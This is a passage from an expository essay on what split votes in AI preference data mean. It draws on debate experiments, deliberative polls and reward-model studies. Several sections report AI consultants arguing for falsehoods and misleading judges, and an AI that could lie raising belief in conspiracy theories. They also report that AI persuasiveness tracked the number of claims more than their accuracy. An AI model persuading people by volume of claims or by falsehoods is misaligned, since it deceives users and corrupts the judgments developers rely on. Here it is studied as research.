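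Results were mixed when AI models did the judging. Carro and colleagues also built panels of judges that were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some copies to hold a true general belief and others a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of three, 25.8% of the correct minority judges gave up their answer, against 17.7% of the incorrect ones. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. If good reasons decided who changed sides, the incorrect minority judges should have given in more often than the correct ones.

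Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, 11.1% of correct minority judges and 27.8% of incorrect ones gave in. Each judge in these panels also had a different demographic persona, so the mix of models may not explain the difference. The judges in the uniform panels may also have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more firmly than the instruction to hold a true one. Either way, a developer should not treat agreement among copies of one model as a sign that their answer is right.

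### Judges who already have opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued the debates and could cite relevant sources.

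Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. The two groups were almost equally accurate before debate, so the sceptics' general views had not made them much worse at judging these particular claims. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

These averages hide how strongly judges followed the consultant. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for consultants who argued for the truth and consultants who argued for a falsehood. Combining their subgroups gives the following accuracy before and after consultancy:

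| Judges | Consultant argued for the truth | Consultant argued for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.0% → 86.1% | 63.9% → 28.6% |
| Sceptical | 60.9% → 81.8% | 57.7% → 46.8% |
| All | 61.9% → 83.9% | 60.9% → 37.4% |

Consultants were somewhat more persuasive when they were right. Among judges who initially disagreed with the consultant, 75% switched when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. But most judges had started with the right answer, so there were more judges to mislead than to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

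The gains from debate in both studies are what we would expect if the judges had an evaluative incapacity that help could fix. The judges lacked information or arguments, the debaters supplied them, and more judges reached the verdict that the researchers already knew to be right. Without an answer key, a developer could not tell a judge whom a consultant had corrected from one whom it had misled, because both would have changed their minds and ended up agreeing with the AI.

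### When there is no accuracy score

The care-home question has no answer key, so raters who agree after an AI's help may only have been persuaded. Current AI systems are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue by text for policy positions in the UK. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. One of those groups included world-champion debaters.

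Suppose an AI consultant persuaded the 20 care-home raters at the same rate, and nobody switched away from the answer it argued for. If it argued for A, about 6 of the 12 who preferred B would switch, and the vote would be 14 to 6 for A. If it argued for B, about 4 of the 8 who preferred A would switch, and the vote would be 16 to 4 for B. Either way, the raters would agree more than before. A developer who had the AI argue for only one answer might conclude that the raters had been unable to judge and that the AI had fixed this.

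Some of the change in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured may have been real learning, since people's views on policy depend partly on facts. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. But accuracy seemed to matter little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. So a rater's feeling that she has learned a lot is poor evidence that she has.

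An AI can also bring moral views closer together by arguing against whichever view a person holds. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In an analysis of 26 people, high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1 and low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, the averages were 7.0 and 4.7.

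Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle as the explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have guarded against it better. If the effect is real, a changed verdict that lasts two weeks may still be a product of persuasion. A longer wait is more informative. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people also forget facts, so a view that fades was not necessarily mistaken.

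Raters may also defer to an AI because they think it knows best, whatever its arguments. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language with help from a model that they knew was usually right. They got 71% right after talking to it, compared with the 75% they would have got by always accepting its answer. The half who had first read arguments for both answers were not measurably more accurate overall, but they moved less towards the model's answer and did better on questions it got wrong. On a value question, such deference would look like convergence, so a developer should avoid telling raters which answer the AI prefers.

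Some research has tested debate on value questions, though without human judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, each argued both sides of every question, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. The judge favoured the same answer in 84.5% of its verdicts on a given question, compared with about 58% expected from coin flips.

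The judge's verdict depended little on which model argued which side. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge relied heavily on its prior beliefs. Its consistency does not show that judges who start out disagreeing would come to agree. When the debaters took turns instead, the judge usually favoured the one who spoke second. A developer could therefore produce agreement through the order alone, by always letting the case for moving the mother go last.

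### Arguing for opposite answers

A developer can test for persuasion by giving two similar groups of raters equally strong AI help that argues for opposite answers. If each group moves towards the answer its AI argued for, the AI has persuaded them. If both groups move to the same answer, the help is more likely to have brought out a judgment they share.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, but with claims of fact. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, where the AI could lie, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

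Two sums separate the effect of the assigned side from movement that both groups share. Let *a* be the change in support for an answer in the group whose AI argued for it, and *b* the change in the group whose AI argued against it:

pull of the assigned side = (a − b) / 2

shared movement = (a + b) / 2

In the first experiment, the pull was 12.9 points and the shared movement was only 0.8. In a later experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Belief rose by 4.6 points when the AI argued for a theory and fell by 11.0 when it argued against one, which gives a pull of 7.8 and a shared movement of 3.2 points towards disbelief. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the shared movement was in the right direction.

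The consultancy sessions of Rahman and colleagues show how easily a developer could mistake such a result for the absence of a right answer. Accuracy rose by 22 points with a truthful consultant and fell by more than 23 with an untruthful one. The pull toward the consultant's side was therefore about 23 points, and the shared movement toward one answer was close to zero, even though every claim had a right answer. When views follow the assigned side, the developer learns that the help is persuasive, but the question may still have a right answer that this kind of help fails to bring out.

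None of these studies gave people help on value questions with the AI's side chosen at random. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) did vary the AI's side on political issues. People who argued for their own view against an AI softened their stance, while people who played devil's advocate as the AI defended their real opinion seemed less willing to reconsider. But that comparison also changed what the people themselves had to argue. The following design is therefore a proposal:

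1. Raters vote privately on the care-home answers. The developer divides them at random into five groups, each with about the same split.
2. One group reads a case for A and another a case for B. Two groups read a debate, one with A's case last and the other with B's case last. The fifth group reads something unrelated.
3. Both cases have the same length and the same number of factual claims, and a specialist removes any claim that is false.
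4. Raters vote again privately, straight away and several months later.

If 40% of raters preferred A at the start, the two groups that read a single case might produce results like these:

| Possible result | Prefer A after the case for A | Prefer A after the case for B | Pull | Shared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views follow the assigned side | 62% | 20% | 21 | +1 |
| Views meet | 85% | 75% | 5 | +40 |
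| Views stay put | 42% | 38% | 2 | 0 |

Version one of the care-home example should produce the second result if the help works, because anyone arguing accurately for B would have to admit that the mother's confusion may be treatable. Version two could produce the first result if raters hold their views weakly, or the third if they hold them firmly. A lasting blind spot that neither case addressed could also produce the third result. The group that read something unrelated is the comparison group, and comparing the two debate groups shows whether an answer benefits from having its case presented last.

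Making the two cases equally strong is the hardest part. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates, models won more often when they argued for the answer they already favoured, perhaps because the judge favoured it too. But a different AI rated their arguments for the opposite answer as clearer and more relevant. So a developer can't rely on quality ratings to show that two cases are equally persuasive. Using several models with different leanings to write each case would help. Even then, both groups could move towards B because it is easier to argue for, or because all the raters share an assumption about old age, so a verdict they share may still be wrong.

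The experiment would also need many more than 20 raters. With 200 in each group, the developer could measure the difference between two groups to within about 10 percentage points. The same raters should also judge some control items, with an AI arguing for each side. If they come to agree on the control items but their views follow the assigned side on the care-home question, their disagreement about the care home probably isn't due to a lack of the kind of knowledge this help supplies. If their views follow the assigned side on the control items too, the help is too weak to show whether the care-home question has a right answer.

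## What deliberative polls show about value disagreement

If a developer gave the care-home raters a balanced briefing, a discussion and a specialist to question, the process would resemble a *deliberative poll*. Political scientists have used this method since the 1990s to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Many of the issues involve values, so the results help show how much people still disagree about values when they are better placed to judge.

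### How the method works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the usual steps:

1. Pollsters survey a random sample of the public before anyone has seen or discussed any material.
2. Participants get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with different views has checked it for accuracy and balance.
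3. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A trained moderator takes each group through the arguments without revealing a personal view.
4. Each group agrees on questions, which a panel of experts with opposing views answers in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original survey again, in confidence.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and takes part in no discussion.

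Groups do not vote or try to reach a joint decision, so participants have less reason to give in than the crowdworkers who earned a bonus for unanimity.

Deliberative polling addresses several causes of poor judgment. Most people have little reason to study a policy when their vote is one among millions, and they often hear arguments mainly from people who agree with them. The briefing gives them facts, the other participants give them unfamiliar arguments, the experts can correct mistakes, and the event gives them time to think. But the method can't correct a mistake in the briefing that the experts also make, and nobody trains participants to weigh one value against another.

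### America in One Room

In September 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. A control group of 844 answered the surveys from home. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans started at the other. In each party, most of those who took a position were also on the same side as the members at its end of the scale. The table gives average ratings before and after the weekend for five of the 26.

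| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees resettle in the US | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
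| Commit to a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Fishkin and colleagues report that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, although their tables of averages show the gap narrowing on 23. They count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The gap widened, though not significantly, on the Green New Deal, on expanding oil and gas production, and on taxing capital gains like wages.

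On 19 of the 26 proposals, the Democratic and Republican averages moved in the same direction, though some of the movements were tiny. If the parties had compromised, we would expect them to move towards each other, but on no proposal did both do so significantly. Democrats became even more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, for example, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

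Both parties therefore seem to have responded to the same facts or arguments. We would expect this if the weekend filled gaps in what people knew, but also if the event favoured one side. A general left-wing bias is unlikely, because the minimum wage and the savings bond, which most Democrats had backed, lost support in both parties. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But they might not have noticed if the briefing left out a good argument.

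People who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. They could only move in that direction, and extreme answers tend to soften when people are asked again. But on every proposal, the gap between the two extremes also closed significantly more than in the control group, so asking twice can't explain the whole change.

After the weekend, the party averages still differed by more than three points on 14 of the 26 proposals. Values may not explain all of the remaining disagreement, because participants could still have lacked a lot of relevant knowledge. The weekend gave them much more help than a leaflet would have, but they had little time for each proposal. Small-group sessions lasted 90 minutes. If each of the five issue areas had one session, a group had about ten minutes per proposal, or about 45 seconds for each of its 13 or so members.

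### Whether the changes lasted

Fishkin and colleagues answer "both no and yes" when asked whether the effects of deliberation last. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants eventually returned to their old views but stayed more engaged in civic life. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed participants and controls again about a year later. They found significant differences between the two groups' voting intentions and between their actual votes, which they attribute to a rise in political engagement.

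Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* makes the stronger claim that participants voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy views they held after deliberating. It also says that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarisation. The researchers' 2021 results support the depolarisation claim for people who started at the extremes, but not for party members in general.

People could return to their old rating of a proposal and still vote differently, because they might care more about an issue or know more about where the candidates stand. Returning to the old rating also doesn't show that they had only gone along with the group, since they may have forgotten the arguments or gone back to hearing only one side. So a developer who repeats a question months after a discussion should also check what raters remember of the relevant facts.

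### Polls about AI systems

Deliberative polls have also asked how AI systems should behave. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab put 38 proposals about chatbots to 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 more as controls. Participants met by video, and software moderated the small groups. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report the answers before and after. One question was whether chatbots should be designed to be humanlike:

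| Country | Humanlike | Not humanlike | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 47.5% → 48.2% | 28.6% → 34.0% | 11.0% → 3.5% |
| Germany | 41.9% → 39.6% | 37.0% → 45.4% | 8.5% → 1.8% |
| Spain | 37.7% → 53.7% | 41.1% → 33.2% | 6.6% → 0.9% |
| United States | 39.4% → 43.4% | 38.8% → 39.0% | 9.1% → 6.1% |

The remaining participants chose the middle of the scale. "Don't know" became rarer everywhere, but the countries did not converge on an answer. Germans started slightly in favour of humanlike chatbots and Spaniards slightly against them, and by the end each country leaned the other way. Hundreds of people took part in each country, so a few persuasive speakers probably don't explain the reversals. Germans and Spaniards may value different things in a chatbot, or they may have heard different points from their experts and fellow participants. The figures compare people only with their own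 earlier answers, so they don't show how much those answers would have changed without the event.

Part of the split arose because the question didn't say whether users would be told how humanlike the chatbot was meant to be. When a follow-up specified that they would not be told, 71.0% of Americans opposed the idea after deliberating. When it specified that they would be told, 51.7% were in favour and 30.6% were opposed. Some people who disagreed about the general question had probably imagined different situations, although people still disagreed when the question was specific.

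Deliberation can also increase disagreement by helping people make up their minds. In Germany, 50.2% opposed letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots before deliberation, and 25.7% were in favour. Afterwards, opposition had barely changed (50.5%), but support had risen to 37.2%. The chance that two Germans picked at random would take opposite sides rose from 26% to 38%. On other proposals, opinion in all four countries moved in the same direction. For example, opposition to chatbots using a person's past conversations without telling them rose from 35.7% to 51.8% in the United States and from 49.4% to 62.1% in Germany.

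The Stanford lab argues that opinions that did not shift also deserve attention, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is a good reason to take them more seriously than answers to an ordinary survey. But answers to the surveys' five factual questions, which work like control items, suggest that many people missed part of the briefing. The briefing contained the answer to a question about the challenges of using chatbots, yet more than half of the German participants still got it wrong. The share of correct answers rose from 30.8% to 43.4% in Germany and from 51.2% to 63.4% in the United States.

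Later polls asked about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one from October 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants found it more acceptable for an agent to help someone with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it. In November 2025, a poll backed by several companies surveyed 503 people in the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were cautious about using agents for high-stakes medical or financial tasks but more open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an action is final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking, not by guessing from location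 or language. As with humanlike chatbots, many people's answers seem to depend on conditions that a short rating question would leave out.

### What discussion adds to information

A deliberative poll gives participants all its help at once, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which part changed their minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) addressed this in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, using a poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed expanding a local airport and then sharing tax revenue between towns, while the other half discussed the same issues in reverse order. Halfway through, the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only prepared to discuss it.

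Discussion changed opinions a lot on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, but only slightly on the airport, which was already a prominent local controversy. This suggests that some of the change deliberative polls measure comes from people forming an opinion for the first time. If so, a developer should expect discussion to change raters' opinions more on unfamiliar questions about AI than on questions they have argued about for years.

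Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and another in Tanzania as evidence that information alone changes opinions little or not at all. The New Haven result doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of expert answers, because the sessions included both. People may also not have read the briefing until they had a discussion to prepare for. A developer could separate these effects by giving one group the briefing and a test on it, a second group the briefing and the experts, and a third group all of that plus discussion.

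### Group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to make groups more extreme, a tendency he calls the *law of group polarisation*. As Fishkin and colleagues summarise it, a group that leans one way will hear more arguments on that side, and its members will then lean further. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their views to fit in. Sunstein's argument would be a serious problem for anyone who takes agreement after discussion as a sign of better judgment.

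Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberative polls are designed to prevent both effects. The briefing and the moderator introduce arguments that nobody in the group would have raised, and because the surveys are confidential, no one has to take a public position.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) tested the worry in *Deliberative Distortions?* with 2,601 cases of one small group discussing one issue, from 21 deliberative polls. They looked for three patterns:

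- *Homogenisation*: the members of a group become more alike.
- *Polarisation*: the group's average moves towards the end of the scale it was already nearer to.
- *Domination*: opinions move towards those of socially advantaged members.

None of these effects was strong or routine. Homogenisation was faint, and on average groups moved slightly towards the middle of the scale and slightly away from the views of advantaged members. If the members of each group had simply persuaded one another to agree, we would expect much stronger homogenisation. The result does not rule out an influence that affects every group alike, such as a one-sided briefing, which could move all the groups in the same direction without making each one more uniform.

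Sunstein's warning and these results are compatible because they apply to different kinds of discussion. Raters who chat without a moderator or a briefing are closer to the conditions he describes. Random assignment helps less when the whole pool leans one way. If 90% of raters prefer B, about one in four random groups of 13 will have nobody who prefers A (0.9¹³ = 0.25). A developer with such a pool would need to place dissenters in groups deliberately or supply their arguments in writing.

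### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion can also help a group without bringing its members closer to the same answer. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are ranking three ways to care for the mother: leaving her at home as she is (Home), paying carers to visit her there (Visits), or moving her into care (Move).

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Home | Visits | Move |
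| Ben | Visits | Move | Home |
| Cal | Move | Home | Visits |

Ann and Cal prefer Home to Visits, Ann and Ben prefer Visits to Move, and Ben and Cal prefer Move to Home. These two-to-one majorities form a *voting cycle*, so whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have a different one.

The cycle depends on Cal, who thinks visits would disrupt the mother's life without making her safe. From least care to most, the options are Home, Visits and Move. Ann and Ben each have a favourite option and like the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Political scientists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Cal's are not single-peaked, because Cal prefers both Home and Move to Visits.

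Now suppose a discussion persuades Cal that visits would provide some real protection. Cal still thinks the mother should move but now ranks Visits second and Home last. Visits then beats Home with the votes of Ben and Cal, and beats Move with the votes of Ann and Ben. The cycle is gone, although no one's first choice has changed. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

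List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether real deliberation has this effect. They measured the largest share of people whose rankings are single-peaked on one common line. In the example, this share rises from two-thirds to 100%. With three options, it can't fall below two-thirds. A ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last, and at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people, so a line with that option in the middle fits at least two-thirds of them.

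Across several deliberative polls, the share rose after deliberation. It rose more on issues people had thought about less, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the answer did not generally increase, so it can't account for the change. Participants seem to have agreed more about what the choice was between while still disagreeing about what to choose.

But the organisers may have supplied the line. A briefing that presents three policies as low, medium and high spending encourages everyone to arrange them that way, even if another arrangement would be just as reasonable. Single-peaked rankings also don't prove that people have the same reasons. Ann might be thinking about the mother's independence, Ben about her safety and Cal about the strain on her daughter, and all three could still arrange the options in the same order.

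Developers can apply this by having raters rank at least three answers, because a choice between two can't show whether raters see the options along the same dimension. If rankings become more single-peaked after a discussion but first choices stay divided, the raters have probably resolved some of their confusion about what is at stake. The remaining division is then more likely to reflect a difference in values.

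### Consensus on moral questions

Deliberative polls don't require participants to agree, but Navajas and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked people to try. At live events in two countries, 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another rated how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios. They then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a shared rating.

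Groups that reached consensus often contained people with extreme views who were not very confident and someone highly confident in a moderate view. Navajas and colleagues call these moderates "confident grays" and find that they had the most influence on the group's rating. They suggest that groups reached consensus through mediation. Because the researchers did not decide who held which view, the study can't show that adding a confident moderate would help a deadlocked group.

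The rating scale also made it easy to compromise. If three people rate moving the mother against her wishes at 0, 5 and 10, they can settle on 5, but the daughter still has to either move her or not. A shared 5 might mean that the group finds the move acceptable under some conditions, that it finds the considerations evenly balanced, or that its members wanted to finish. A developer who lets groups agree on a score should also ask them what the daughter should do.

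### Group statements written by AI

An AI system can also look for wording that a divided group will accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built one at Google DeepMind and tested it with a total of 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement that did best in a simulated vote. Members then criticised it, and the system revised it.

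People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also moved closer together. A text analysis suggested that successful statements incorporated dissenters' objections while respecting the majority view. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of people in the UK.

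Independent tests of AI mediation are still scarce, and the study does not settle what the agreement means. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the 56% does not show that the AI would do better than a professional. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Because it chose statements for their predicted popularity, it may also have selected vague ones. For example, all 20 care-home raters could endorse "the family should balance safety and independence" without any of them changing their mind about the move.

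*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI agents that deliberate on users' behalf, on the grounds that AI-mediated deliberation takes users too much time. This might be useful for finding acceptable policies. But the users don't hear the arguments themselves, so agreement between their agents is poor evidence of what they would think if they had.

### Whether a compromise is a verdict

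Suppose the care-home raters agree that the mother should try a month in care, with a promise that she can go home if she is unhappy. Twelve of them may still think her safety matters most, and eight may still think her wishes do. They have found a plan everyone can accept, but that doesn't show which of the original answers was better.

Sometimes a compromise is also the best answer. A trial month could give the family information that neither side had, and some people would argue that a fair plan should give weight to every reasonable view. In these cases the raters have found a third option that they judge better than the other two, and they should prefer it even when deciding alone. If they accept it only because the others would not accept their first choice, they still disagree about the original question.

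A developer can distinguish compromise from a change of mind by privately asking each rater what they would advise if the decision were theirs alone, and what they could accept as the group's advice. If only the answers to the second question converge, the group has compromised. If the answers to both converge, the raters may have changed their minds, but the developer would still need to check whether good reasons or social pressure changed them. Even when the reasons are good, agreement after a weekend of deliberation falls far short of the agreement between ideal judges that some philosophers have in mind.

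Compromise is most dangerous when a right answer exists. In version one of the care-home example, some raters might think the mother's sudden confusion needs urgent medical attention, while others take it for the normal course of dementia. They could compromise by advising the daughter to wait two weeks before taking her mother to a doctor. That advice might satisfy everyone, but if the mother has delirium, the delay could seriously harm her.

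## How to read the disagreement that remains in preference data

Few developers can brief, question and reconvene all their raters. Usually they have only a file of prompts, paired answers and votes, some of them split. They have to train on this data anyway, so they need a view about what the split votes mean.

### Three interpretations of a split vote

Many people who build reward models treat disagreement as noise. They assume that one answer is better and that raters who chose the other made a mistake, usually without defending that assumption. For example, a simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) gives every answer one true reward, and its raters disagree only because of random error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a long line of methods that infer a single true label for each item and count any departure from it as a mistake. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from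 Preferences* (2026) allows for real disagreement, but only about how good each answer is. Its definition doesn't cover a 12–8 split over which answer is better.

Others think disagreement reflects real differences between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) criticizes standard training for assuming one reward function for a whole population. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say the resulting reward model describes a "mythical user" who may resemble nobody.

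A smaller group thinks some comparisons have no right answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes how preference data are collected, because raters generally have to choose one answer and cannot call the two incomparable. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses the example of Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the student could know every consequence of both options and still find neither better.

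Supporters of this last view argue from the structure of values and rely little on split votes. Sartre's student is one person who can't rank two options, which is different from 20 people who rank them differently. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some conflicts of value can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. That may be true of the care-home question, but the right choice can still involve a real loss.

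### What the Bradley-Terry model records

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two answers' scores, r_B and r_A, into the chance that a rater prefers B:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_B − r_A)))

For the 12–8 vote, in which 60% of raters chose B, the gap is therefore:

r_B − r_A = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Each of the three interpretations can produce this vote:

| Interpretation | What the raters might be like | Share choosing B | Reward gap |
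|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | B is better, and each rater sees this 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 |
| Real differences | 60% always prefer B and 40% always prefer A | 60% | 0.41 |
| No verdict | Nobody can rank the answers, but B comes second on the screen and 60% pick it | 60% | 0.41 |

The model assigns the pair a single number, which cannot record which row is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, says the model is useful because it makes training simple, and that it does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

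A more sophisticated model would not help if it had only the same votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when two populations would produce the same anonymous forced choices, any test for telling them apart is wrong at least half the time about one of them. Even if people with no verdict choose as if by a fair coin, as the paper assumes, a 60–40 vote is compatible with anything from none to 80% of the answers coming from such people. At 80%, their answers split evenly and the other 20% all go to the majority option. Repeated questions and an option to abstain supply the missing information, but most preference datasets contain neither.

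### Why raters split in two large datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out why raters disagree about chatbot answers. It uses the individual votes behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the scores.

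Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
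| Prompt can be read in several ways | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
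| False or garbled content | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a single disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's differing tastes and perspectives, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

They also tested what reward models learn from such pairs. The table shows the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave to its own preferred answer:

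| Training data | Raters agreed | Raters split | Raters split, with strong preferences on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority label only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MultiPref, every vote | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HelpSteer2, majority label only | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| HelpSteer2, every vote | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the models preferred one response as strongly in pairs that split the annotators as in pairs the annotators agreed on. On HelpSteer2, their preferences were only slightly weaker for split pairs. Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence on both kinds of pair but hardly helped them distinguish the two. A developer therefore can't find split pairs by looking for small gaps between the models' scores.

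The result about reward models is fairly secure, though the models were small and are now old. The result about causes is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues decided for themselves why raters had disagreed. They didn't ask raters for their reasons, repeat questions or offer help. Three of them coded 50 further pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). In their example about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, one answer has 356 words and the other 53. Length is an obvious explanation for a split there, but the data would look the same if a tired rater had clicked the wrong button.

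The categories also describe features of the prompts and answers, and none of them covers a careless rater. When a split comes from a slip, the coder will probably attribute it to the most visible difference between the two answers, so the coding may overstate the share of real disagreement. Still, slips are unlikely to explain nearly all of these splits, because people do differ about how long an answer should be and whether a chatbot should refuse. The data are evidence against pure noise, but they can't be used to estimate how much noise there is.

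They are even weaker evidence about whether questions lack right answers. Most of the splits concern style, and a preference for short answers needn't conflict with anyone's values. Some may be due to underspecification, since an explanation that suits a schoolchild is too simple for a physicist and prompts often omit who is asking. The last row of the table of causes suggests evaluative incapacity. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a user asks for an algorithm from number theory and the two answers recommend different ones, so a rater who has never studied the subject could only guess.

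### Hidden context and the Borda count

If raters do differ, training still has to combine their votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the standard method combines them. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data *hidden context*. Examples include who the rater is, how she understood the instructions, what she knows and how tired she was.

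A Bradley-Terry model trained on preference data from raters who disagree provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of votes an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

Suppose the care-home raters also see answer C, which recommends leaving the mother at home with no extra help. The 12 who put safety first rank the answers B, A, C. The 8 who put her wishes first rank them A, C, B.

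| | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home with more help | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
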